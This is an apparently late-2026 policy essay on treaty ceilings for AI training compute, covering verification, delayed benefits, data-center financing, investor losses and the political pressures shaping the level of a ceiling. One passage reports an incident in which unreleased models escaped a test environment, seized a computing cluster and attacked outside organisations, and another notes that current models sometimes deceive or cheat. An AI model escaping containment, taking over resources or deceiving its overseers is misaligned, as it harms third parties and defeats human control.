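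Supporters of a ceiling can argue to both governments that being ahead won't protect them from a system nobody controls. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reports that some Chinese commentators already hold a similar view, that even the winner of a race could not escape the risks.

### Keeping an agreement

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of the IFP analysis, warn that even if both countries signed, the economic and military value of stronger AI could tempt either side to defect. They propose technology that would let rivals check how chips are being used without seeing each other's secrets. Chips might report on the code they run, inspectors might repeat small samples of a computation, or power meters might reveal the type of work. None of this is mature, and by some optimistic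 measures barely 50 people are working on it. Without such technology, they write, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing".

*The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Amodei concedes a verifiable limit between the United States and China may not be achievable.

This difficulty applies to every ceiling but is worst for low ones, which are the easiest to break in secret. Even with a ceiling of 10^27, inspectors would have to check what the known clusters were doing. But counting the computation in a training run is probably easier than judging whether a company's research has become dangerous, which the IFP's preferred approach would require.

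### The benefits a ceiling would delay

The IFP says governments should not decide lightly to slow AI, because more advanced models could speed up economic growth and lead to new technologies and cures. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay would lead to the deaths of people who would otherwise have been cured.

In the Carnegie paper's model, a 100-megawatt American data center that opens a year late loses $543 million, a little over 5% of its lifetime value. Scaled up in proportion, that is more than $5 billion for a gigawatt. This would be a fair estimate of the damage from a rule that kept a finished site switched off for a year, but not from a ceiling on training, which would leave the site running.

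The economic argument applies to a headroom cap only where a benefit depends on a model larger than the cap allows. The length of the delay would then depend on how fast algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a model that would take 10^28 FLOP today would fit under a ceiling of 10^27 in about two years. In the meantime, customers could keep using existing models, and developers could still train any model that needed less than 10^27 FLOP.

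The loss would be far larger under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, because the Scher proposal's research ban would also block progress from better algorithms. The proposal's exception for medical technology might not cover a general model that is good at medicine.

Ceiling supporters can accept these drawbacks and still want the delay, since a model capable enough to speed up medical research might also help someone design a pathogen. A two-year delay would hold back both uses and give society time to develop better safeguards. The IFP adds that sustained progress can depend on safety, and that slowing the automation of AI research would not necessarily slow innovation overall. Like Leicht, it fears that unprepared politicians will react to a crisis with something cruder, such as a ban on new data centers. A headroom cap agreed in advance might make that less likely, although the IFP doesn't propose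 one.

### Why run size is a poor measure of danger

A FLOP ceiling is based on the assumption that larger training runs produce more dangerous models. This is partly true, but recent progress has weakened the connection. The IFP reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, has been doubling about every seven months, or more than tripling each year. The record for the largest known training run has stood for over a year, so unless developers have kept larger runs secret, capabilities have risen rapidly without them.

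The IFP lists possible sources of progress besides the size of the first training phase: reinforcement learning, better algorithms, better data, distillation from other models, and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Outsiders know little about how much each contributes. A ceiling on all training compute would cover reinforcement learning, but the other sources could still make a model more dangerous at the same number of FLOP.

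Some of the harm also depends on how companies use a model after training. In the July 2026 incident that alarmed Amodei, copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. A training ceiling above those models would not have prevented it. The IFP also cites research in which already available models designed working viral genomes and beat virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

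This argument is strongest against a headroom cap, because every model that exists when the cap is agreed stays legal, including any that are already dangerous. A ceiling of 10^24, however imprecise the number, would at least prevent new models on anything like the present scale. The economic and rivalry arguments, by contrast, weaken as the ceiling rises. An opponent can therefore argue that a ceiling low enough to protect people would do too much harm in other ways, while a ceiling high enough to avoid that harm would offer little protection.

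However, some of the opponent's arguments weaken others. If run size has little to do with what a model can do, the United States loses little by agreeing to limit it. The rivalry argument assumes that large runs are valuable, in which case limiting them also restrains capability.

The IFP would set thresholds for the automation of AI research instead of the size of training runs. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, to develop guidelines on when the risk becomes unacceptable, what a company should then do, and how much human oversight automated research needs. The IFP does not claim that current automation justifies a slowdown. It hopes people who disagree about how fast AI will improve could still agree on what to do if a threshold is crossed.

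This is closer to the danger than a FLOP count, but harder to measure. As of August 2026, Anthropic's benchmarks showed its recent models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speedup. Two governments could disagree in the same way about whether a company had crossed a threshold, and each would have a stake in the answer. Supporters of FLOP ceilings accept that run size is a rough proxy, but MIRI is right that inspectors can at least check it before training begins. That is a reason to combine a ceiling with capability tests and controls on how companies run their models.

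### Amodei's objection to stopping

Amodei's position is different, though people on both sides tend to miss the distinction. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. If Anthropic ever lost that last belief, he writes, it would stop. Unlike Trump and Sacks, he also supports legislation to slow frontier development.

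His view of slowing down has changed with the technology. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of later ones. Current models can act on their own and sometimes deceive or cheat, so researchers could now use extra time well. He maintains that a coordinated slowdown would give them that time without the United States losing its lead.

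None of his three reasons rules out a ceiling above today's frontier. Developers could keep training below 10^27 FLOP, and he defines pacing as allowing training and technical progress to continue. His objection does apply to a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP combined with a research ban, which would come close to the pause he rejects.

Mowshowitz disputes the third reason, saying Amodei asserts without argument that good practice can make the risks very small. If that assertion is wrong, a slower pace may only postpone the danger, and the case for a strict ceiling becomes much stronger. Sacks's challenge also applies, because a company that wants less development can start with its own. Amodei answers that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without the government's help, and Anthropic would lose ground to its rivals if it slowed down alone.

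## Whether investors could be repaid under a cap

A ceiling on training compute could cost shareholders a great deal while barely affecting lenders. Lenders to a data center are owed a fixed sum with interest, which the site can cover by selling inference. Shareholders in the site's tenant have mostly paid for the profits of a company that keeps growing, and inference sales may never earn enough to justify its share price.

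### How Meta paid for Hyperion

The financing of Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana, is unusually well documented. In October 2025, Meta formed a joint venture with funds run by Blue Owl Capital, a private-credit firm. According to Meta (2025), the venture owns the campus and will spend about $27 billion on buildings, power, cooling and network connections. The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%, and they split the cost in the same proportion. Meta contributed land and the construction it had already started. The funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and Meta took out about $3 billion.

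Most of the money comes from lenders. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Blue Owl Seal $30 Billion Private Capital Deal for AI* (2025) reports over $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity. Fortune (2025) reported that the bond investor PIMCO bought some of the debt and the asset manager BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of it.

The venture's budget doesn't list any chips, so Meta presumably buys those itself. They probably cost more than everything else. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build (Wallace, 2026, *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple’s terms*). If the venture's $27 billion pays for the 1.6 gigawatts that Epoch AI projects for early 2028, the buildings and power equipment cost about $17 billion per gigawatt. That would leave $33 billion to $43 billion per gigawatt for chips and other computing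 equipment.

Meta rents the whole campus on leases with an initial term of four years and options to extend. The property news site Bisnow notes that leases of this size usually run for at least ten years. According to findvalue23's investment blog post in *Study*, the leases start in June 2029 and can run for five periods of four years. If construction is late, Meta must still pay the full rent but gets credits later. It also covers any costs above 105% of the budget.

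Such a short lease would normally worry lenders, so Meta added a guarantee for the first 16 years. If Meta leaves and certain conditions are met, it pays the venture an amount that depends on the campus's value at that time, up to a maximum. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) credits this guarantee with setting off a bidding war among lenders.

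If Meta left and the campus had lost much of its value, Meta would take the first loss, up to the guarantee's cap. The venture's owners, whose equity is less than a tenth of the financing, would take the next loss, and then the bondholders would lose money. Meta would still have its chips and could move them elsewhere.

If a ceiling took effect in 2030, Meta would normally owe rent until at least June 2033, unless its leases let it leave early because of a change in the law. Bisnow links the short leases to Meta's uncertainty about its long-term need for AI training compute. A ceiling could reduce that need. Hyperion's lenders have in effect already accepted the risk that Meta won't want a training site, in exchange for a guarantee from Meta, which is very profitable.

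Other sites depend on weaker tenants than Meta, whose revenue rose 28% to $60.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Most of that revenue comes from advertising, which a compute ceiling would hardly affect, while a landlord renting to an AI developer depends on the developer's revenue from AI.

### Signed obligations and announced targets

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). The total consists of $1.3 trillion in future lease payments and $1.9 trillion in other purchases, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026, *AI基建掀起军备竞赛*). Alphabet has committed over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta has committed over $800 billion, nearly half of it for data center leases that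 haven't started, some with payments spread over 30 years.

Not all of these contracts are for AI. Meta's total includes consumer hardware, and Alphabet's and Amazon's include content licences. The count also leaves out existing leases and debts, so it doesn't cover everything the companies owe.

Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of commitments in early November, almost all for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. About $213.8 billion is for arrangements that Anthropic can terminate or that start only if certain conditions hold, which leaves roughly $680 billion that looks firm. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts without fixed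 dollar amounts.

| Amount | Who | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Over $3 trillion | Five technology companies | Signed leases and purchases |
| About $680 billion | Anthropic | Signed, with no reported exit or starting condition |
| $213.8 billion | Anthropic | Signed, but conditional or open to termination |
| $150–175 billion | Anthropic | Company's estimate of further payments |
| $745 billion | Large technology companies | Expected AI infrastructure spending in 2026 |
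| About $1.4 trillion | OpenAI | Chief executive's statement, November 2025 |
| $500 billion | Stargate | Announced target |

The 2026 spending figure comes from *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026). Meta alone planned to spend $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72 billion the year before. A company can cut only the part of such a plan that it hasn't yet signed contracts for.

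OpenAI's figure is the hardest to interpret. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a social media post that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The post is more than a year old, and he didn't separate binding orders from options and plans.

Adding these rows together would count some money twice. Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, and three of those companies are in the first row. They are signing contracts for land, power and chips partly because Anthropic has agreed to rent the capacity. If Anthropic couldn't pay, they would still have to honour those contracts.

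### Two accounts of what the money buys

On one account, investors are paying for a utility that sells inference. Customers already buy large amounts of it, and the revenue repays the cost of the site, so the owner has little reason to care whether any single training run exceeds 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre seems to hold roughly this view, since he predicts that the hardware would stay useful under his cap.

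Anthropic's results for the first half of 2026 support this. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports revenue of $16.28 billion. Computing cost $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research, including infrastructure. Each dollar spent on serving customers therefore brought in about $6.80. Four fifths of the computing bill went toward future models, and revenue from existing models covered the cost of serving them and most of the research.

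On the other account, investors are paying for models that don't exist yet. Dina (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work* that Zuckerberg approved up to $200 billion for AI infrastructure before anyone at Meta could tell him it would work. Meta had no cloud business to rent out its data centers, although it has since confirmed plans for one. Its shareholders were therefore not buying inference revenue from outside customers.

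At the end of November, the stock market valued Anthropic at $1.42 trillion, about 21 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate and over 140 times its adjusted operating profit, which excludes stock-based pay and some charitable charges. If investors eventually want to pay 15 times profit, Anthropic would need about $95 billion a year in profit to keep that valuation, which is more than its current annual revenue of about $68 billion.

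Anthropic also attributes its growth to new releases. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets recursive self-improvement as the core of the company's business plan. He says Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. He blames the company's weaker third quarter partly on models that people disliked and an impressive model from OpenAI.

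But most of this evidence is about falling behind competitors. Customers who leave Anthropic because OpenAI has a better model might stay if a common ceiling kept both companies from building a larger one. A developer's need to keep up with its rivals therefore doesn't show that the industry as a whole needs ever larger runs.

Under a ceiling, models of similar size would probably become more alike. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes customers already switching to cheaper and openly available models. If the leading companies couldn't stay ahead, they might sell just as much inference at much thinner margins. Lenders would therefore care more about how far prices fell than about whether the chips stayed busy.

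### Breaking even on one gigawatt

The published cost figures allow a rough test. Take $55 billion, the middle of Zuckerberg's range, and assume that $40 billion of it buys chips and other equipment that last five years. The other $15 billion buys buildings and power equipment that last 20. If investors want 8% a year, the annual payment on an asset that costs C and lasts n years is

C × 0.08 / (1 − 1.08^(−n)).

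That gives $10.0 billion a year for the chips and $1.5 billion for the buildings, or $11.5 billion in total.

Zuckerberg also says a gigawatt costs about $15 billion a year to operate, but doesn't explain what that includes. Electricity can't be the main item, because a gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which cost about $600 million at $70 each. The $15 billion probably includes the cost of the chips and buildings, since chips, buildings and electricity together come to about $12 billion, leaving a plausible $3 billion for maintenance, staff and everything else. If it doesn't include the chips and buildings, the full cost is about $26.5 billion a year. The table uses both figures.

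A developer that keeps building new models may be able to keep its prices steady, but it needs most of its chips for research. In Anthropic's first-half accounts, only a fifth of computing spending went to serving customers. If the developer stops building new models, it can sell the whole site's output, but competition will probably reduce what each chip earns. The table shows how much revenue a gigawatt of customer-serving chips must earn in its first year for the site to break even over five years.

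| Case | Share of site serving customers | Revenue needed at $15 billion a year | Revenue needed at $26.5 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier models, steady revenue per chip | 20% | $75 billion | $133 billion |
| No new models, steady revenue per chip | 100% | $15 billion | $26.5 billion |
| No new models, revenue per chip falls 30% a year | 100% | $26 billion | $45 billion |
| No new models, revenue per chip falls 50% a year | 100% | $35 billion | $63 billion |

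At Anthropic's ratio of $6.80 in revenue per dollar of serving cost, a gigawatt of customer-serving chips would bring in about $102 billion a year on the lower cost figure and $180 billion on the higher one, both more than the revenue required in any row of the table. A site that stopped all research could cut its prices by 85% and still break even. If revenue per chip kept falling 30% a year after the cut, it could cut them by only about 75%.

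This calculation assumes the developer can sell five times as much inference, so it may be less reassuring to lenders than it looks. Under a strict ceiling, every developer would be trying to do that at once, and companies with spare computing to rent out, such as Meta, would add to the supply. Prices might fall by more than 85%, especially in the first year, when customers would have had little time to find new uses.

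The owner doesn't need to fill the site, though. If customers bought no more than they do now and prices held, a fifth of the chips would still earn about $20 billion per gigawatt on the lower cost figure, more than the $15 billion needed. The owner would fall short only if total spending on inference dropped by more than about a quarter, or somewhat less once staff, sales and other costs outside the data center are included.

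The annual cost also depends on how long the chips last. It rises from $15 billion to about $20.5 billion if they last only three years, and falls to about $12.7 billion if they last seven. Companies disagree about how long to expect. In 2025, Amazon shortened the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. A ceiling wouldn't necessarily make old chips last longer, because newer chips would still do more inference per megawatt.

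The "no new models" rows also describe a much harsher restriction than a headroom cap, which would still let developers release better models. The closest match to those rows would be a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP combined with a research ban.

### Whether current revenue covers the contracts

A site can break even on this arithmetic while its tenant runs out of money, because developers have signed for far more computing than their present customers pay for. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. Anthropic blamed computing bought at short notice, which costs much more than computing under its long-term contracts.

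Anthropic's commitments through 2030 average about $105 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow by more than half to cover them, even before staff costs. Earlier in the year, revenue more than doubled in a single quarter, but *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026) estimates from the quarterly totals that it barely grew between July and September. Price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off the third quarter's growth.

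Anthropic has time to adjust. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the $69.8 billion due over the following year. It has also been moving business customers to multi-year contracts with minimum spending, but by June customers had committed only about $10.8 billion under those contracts. Many of its other customers can cut their use or leave with little notice.

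A ceiling would therefore be safest for lenders if it arrived after demand for inference had grown to match the contracts, or if it was high enough to let that demand keep growing. An analyst quoted by Rubio-Licht says AI companies need some combination of higher prices, lower serving costs and longer-lived equipment, and thinks those that can't improve at least two will depend on outside funding. A ceiling would probably make it harder to raise prices, so developers would have to rely mostly on the other two. It would also reduce the money they needed for the largest training runs, but if a contract charged for unused computing, they would save money only if they found another use for the chips.

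### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Companies selling stock in the United States must warn buyers about the main risks. Anthropic's warnings fill about 94 pages, and several concern limits on AI development. The company says that it signs long contracts "based on revenue expectations that may not be realized", and that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue growth.

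According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the prospectus warns that tighter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors elsewhere develop AI faster. A treaty that also bound China would remove much of that risk but could slow the whole industry's growth.

The filing also describes losses that a ceiling might help to prevent. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports its warnings that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a major incident. Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25%. Suppose a catastrophe would make the shares worthless and a treaty cut its probability from 20% to 15%. The chance that the shares keep their value would then rise from 80% to 85%, making them about 6% more valuable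 on average. Shareholders would gain financially if the treaty reduced the shares' value by less than that when no catastrophe occurred. The reduction would probably be larger if the share price depends on rapid growth, so shareholders might still lose overall, but the lower risk of catastrophe would offset part of the loss.

Shareholders also accepted limited control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company must balance their financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of other people its conduct affects. A company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Investors who bought the stock in November could hardly claim surprise if Anthropic slowed down voluntarily. They would have a stronger claim if a treaty forced it to slow down, although the warnings about regulation would weaken that claim too.

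### How markets took the news of a slowdown

Amodei's first pacing essay appeared on Saturday, September 12, more than two months before Anthropic's shares started trading, so there was no Anthropic share price to show how investors reacted. The public reactions came from executives, as Parekh (2026) recalls in *AI*. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceXAI agreed with Amodei within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Huang sells the chips, so he might have more to lose from a slowdown than the people who buy them. These few public statements are poor evidence of what investors thought.

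A cleaner test of investors' reaction came on November 30, when Anthropic announced its waiting period and the six-week training delay. The shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading. They closed at $106.45, up almost 16%, on more than twice the previous day's volume (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*). That was the highest close since the listing, and the day's gain added about $190 billion to the company's value.

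Reuters also reported that day that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, and cybersecurity companies' shares rose by around 8 to 12%. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes rumours about such a breakthrough over the preceding weekend. Investors may have been buying Anthropic because of what its models could do rather than because it was slowing down. The Nasdaq also rose 1.45%, and some buyers were probably looking for a bargain after the stock had fallen below its $83 offer price the week before.

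Investors may also have already known part of the news. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), published on the day of the listing, reports that the prospectus had disclosed that Anthropic delayed training a new base model by more than a month for security reasons. If that was the same delay, investors had known about it for at least 11 days.

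Even without these complications, the delay was too short to reveal much. If investors discount future profits at 10% a year, pushing all of Anthropic's profits back by six weeks makes the company worth about 1% less. Nobody could detect a 1% effect on a day when the stock moved 16%. At the same rate, a five-year delay would reduce the value by 38%, and a ceiling might have no end date.

A treaty would differ from the delay in other ways, some better for investors and some worse. Anthropic slowed down alone, so it risked losing customers to competitors, which a common ceiling would largely avoid. But it could reverse its decision whenever it liked and kept selling its existing models, and investors may have taken the announcement as a sign of confidence or of better relations with regulators. A ceiling would affect every developer and cloud provider at once, and they couldn't reverse it at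 will. The rise is at most weak evidence that shareholders don't panic when a delay is announced.

Signs of weaker demand may have hurt valuations more. Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that the implied value of Anthropic, which was not yet listed, fell by about 4% on its third-quarter revenue. Blodget, writing in October, linked a steep fall in the shares of CoreWeave and similar companies, which borrow to buy chips and rent them out, partly to Anthropic's slower growth. Interest rates were also rising, which is bad for any company with large debts. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq had their worst November since 2008, partly because of doubts that AI investment would be profitable. Investors seem worried about whether the sites will be profitable, but these falls are weak evidence of how they would value a limit on the size of training runs.

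### Who would bear the losses

If a ceiling reduced the value of computing, the loss would first fall on whoever had promised to pay for the capacity. A developer whose contract charges for unused capacity would still owe the cloud provider in full. If the developer ran out of money, the cloud provider would have a half-empty site and its own bills for leases, power and chips. Lenders to the site would lose money only after the tenant, any guarantor and the owners had failed to cover the debt.

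This order protects lenders well when one tenant fails and another can take over the building, but less well when the same rule hits every possible tenant. Dina reports that the International Monetary Fund calls a related problem "wrong-way risk", in which the revenue promised to support an investment disappears just as the investment goes bad. A strict ceiling could have that effect across the industry, but a headroom cap probably wouldn't, because most of the work at the sites could continue.

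Some companies would gain, including Anthropic, which pays a premium for computing at short notice. That computing would become cheaper if a ceiling freed the chips other developers use for research. The companies that borrowed to buy those chips and rent them out would lose as much revenue as Anthropic saved.

Governments could compensate investors who lose money under a cap, and Germany's exit from nuclear power is a useful precedent. In 2010, the German government extended the permitted operating lives of the country's reactors. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it reversed the decision and set closing dates for all of them, the last at the end of 2022. The operators sued. In 2016, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the closures and ruled that they weren't an expropriation. But it found that the companies deserved compensation for electricity they had been entitled to generate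 since 2002 and could no longer produce before the closing dates, and for money they had invested because of the 2010 extension before the government reversed it.

The court didn't require payment for the additional electricity promised in 2010. The government settled with four companies in 2021 for about €2.4 billion. The Swedish company Vattenfall received €1.4 billion of that and dropped an international arbitration case in which it had demanded more than €4.7 billion.

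A data center owner's claim would be weaker in some respects, because a campus could keep operating under a training ceiling, while the reactors had to close. By analogy with the German ruling, the owner couldn't recover profits expected from future models but might recover money spent in reliance on a government's assurances. The sums could still be much larger than Germany's, since the entire settlement there was about a twentieth of what Zuckerberg says one gigawatt costs to build.

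In the United States, the government must pay for property it seizes, but usually not for a regulation that merely makes property less valuable. Since the Penn Central case of 1978, courts deciding whether a regulation requires compensation have weighed the size of the loss, the nature of the rule and what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing. An owner who could still sell inference from every chip would probably struggle to win, but one whose chips had to stay switched off would have a better case. Foreign investors might also be able to use an investment treaty, as Vattenfall did.

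An owner's reasonable expectations also depend on when governments announce the ceiling. A company that had already bought its chips could argue that it had no warning. That would be much harder to argue for a company that signed for a 2030 site after the ceiling was published, and its lenders could ask for a guarantee like Meta's before lending.

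## How spending plans shape the level governments would accept

A ceiling is easiest to agree on when it is above the largest training run possible on the clusters that powerful companies have already paid for. No company then has to give up a planned run or explain a change of plan to its lenders. But companies keep building while governments negotiate, so that level keeps rising.

The table shows the largest training run that the largest single site at each stage could complete in 100 days, at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers. A ceiling at that level would let any site do the largest run it could manage alone.

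| What the ceiling has to spare | Largest site | H100-equivalents | Lowest ceiling that spares it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites running in April 2026 | New Carlisle | 0.69 million | 2.4×10^27 FLOP |
| Sites running at the end of November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.48 million | 5.1×10^27 FLOP |
| Sites due by the end of 2028 | Stargate New Mexico | 5.1 million | 1.8×10^28 FLOP |
| Announced plans | Hyperion at 5 gigawatts | About 13 million | 4.5×10^28 FLOP |

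The last row assumes that Meta gets as much computing from each megawatt as Epoch AI projects for Hyperion's first 1.6 gigawatts. The ceiling needed to spare every working site more than doubled in seven months, and sparing Meta's announced plans too would raise it almost ninefold. Companies that link several sites could ask for an even higher ceiling, but they might also accept a lower one, since few would want to use a whole site's output on one model.

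### From a building site to a number in a treaty

A tight ceiling would cost a few companies a great deal and give everyone else a somewhat lower chance of catastrophe. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Older industries provide plenty of evidence for this. Farm subsidies, for example, survive although most voters pay for them. AI fits the pattern well because the companies that would lose are few and easy to name.

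Jobs and tax revenue could lead local politicians to side with the companies against a training ceiling, though this is only an inference. When Meta announced Hyperion in December 2024, it promised about 500 permanent jobs and up to 5,000 construction jobs at the peak. Under a ceiling, the permanent staff would still have a site to run, and most construction workers will leave when the building is finished anyway. The jobs most at risk are at expansions and future campuses, which companies might build more slowly if they couldn't use them for larger runs.

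Many savers have a stake too. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026), roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on AI, and a record one third of the country's wealth is in those stocks. A 10% fall in AI stocks would therefore take about 4% off the whole market, and pension funds that track the market would share the loss. Lenders are less exposed to a headroom cap, because revenue from inference can repay their loans. But if share prices fell suddenly, a finance minister might react before knowing who would really lose money.

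No government has negotiated a compute ceiling, so the claim that these pressures would lead governments to choose a higher one is an inference from how other negotiations have gone.

The incentive to announce more before talks begin is also an inference. If companies expect the ceiling to spare existing plans, a larger plan might get them a higher ceiling, and a company loses little if it announces a site and later cancels it. Similarly, when boat owners expect regulators to share out fishing quotas according to past catches, some fish harder beforehand to build up a record. But there is no public evidence that an AI company has announced a site to influence a ceiling, and companies have other reasons to announce, such as securing electricity and raising money.

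The strength of the incentive to announce more capacity depends on the rule. Under a single ceiling for all companies, a company that announces an enormous site also raises the limit for its rivals, but has to deal with the site's neighbours alone. If each company's allowance were based on its own capacity, it would keep the whole benefit of announcing more. Governments could ignore announcements and count only financed capacity, but companies would then have a reason to sign contracts early, which would leave more money at risk when the ceiling took effect.

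### What the companies have won in Washington

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The voluntary, one-page agreement calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The companies also promised to work to keep their AI tools from breaking into other people's systems. The reported commitments do not include a limit on training.

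On the same occasion, Trump repeated his support for building data centers quickly. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters story, he said the companies would make "massive contributions to communities". He expressed this support to reporters, and it wasn't in the reported terms of the accord, so it is weak evidence of a bargain. But it shows that the administration saw no conflict between safety commitments and faster construction, probably because the commitments it chose didn't restrict construction.

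The accord requires little of the companies. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that it leaves them to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The White House has since given developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. This adds some pressure, but nobody has set a compute ceiling for the auditors to enforce.

The administration had already tried to make data centers easier for the public to accept by obtaining the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March, under which AI companies would pay for the grid upgrades their sites need. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) presents the pledge as a way to lower household bills. E&E News' *What to know about Trump's AI deal* notes that the official fact sheet doesn't specify how much of the grid the promise covers. Companies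 are planning nearly 680 data centers in the United States, and the Electric Power Research Institute estimates that data centers could need 9 to 17% of the country's electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5% now. If the pledge works, it will help companies build faster, and a training-compute ceiling will have to be set higher to spare their sites.

Some of the industry's leaders also give politicians a lot of money. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. AI executives and investors were among its largest individual donors that year. The donations presumably helped them be heard, but Trump has his own reasons to favor data centers, including competition with China.

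Even the company that argues most strongly for slowing down has lobbied for a fairly weak law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which is already before Congress, and thought it might even add legal obstacles to stopping the release of a dangerous model. The following month, Amodei published his outline for legislation with speed limits and pacing, so the leaked draft may no longer represent what Anthropic wants.

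### Opposition from neighbours, voters and employees

Many communities no longer want data centers. *US tech companies that build AI data centres in other countries* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Jamaica Gleaner, describes them as "politically toxic". Companies now promise host communities more money and more openness, and say they will ask for smaller public subsidies, probably because jobs and tax revenue have not been enough to win people over.

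The same story credits anger over data centers and electricity prices with helping Democrats in the November midterm elections, which gave them control of both houses of Congress from January. But Transformer's post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, though it judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups had done well.

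However, voters who oppose a data center don't necessarily support a compute ceiling. People who object to a site's electricity use gain nothing if its chips are switched from training to serving customers, because the chips still need power. Local opposition could still lower the ceiling governments would accept, by stopping some sites before anyone has paid for them.

National policy is pushing the other way. In November the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines. The bill now goes to the House. Trump has also threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centers abroad, without giving details. If the threat keeps more sites in the United States, more American towns and contractors will depend on them.

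The public is more open to slowing AI itself. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 17 to 20, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development. The poll didn't measure what they would give up to slow it or whether they would support a limit on training.

The employees' letter on pacing is stronger evidence that the industry won't resist every limit. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. They want to be able to slow down later, with a government making sure that everyone does, but the letter doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause". The letter is mainly about AI systems that automate AI research,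 and it doesn't specify a limit on the size of a training run.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, and that pacing more capable models was "in everyone's interest". Competitors can sincerely believe this and still keep building. Suppose two companies each plan a run of 3×10^27 FLOP, mainly for fear that the other will. Both might prefer a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, even after buying the chips, because neither would fall behind and both could use the chips for something else. The acceptable ceiling could then be well below what the sites can support.

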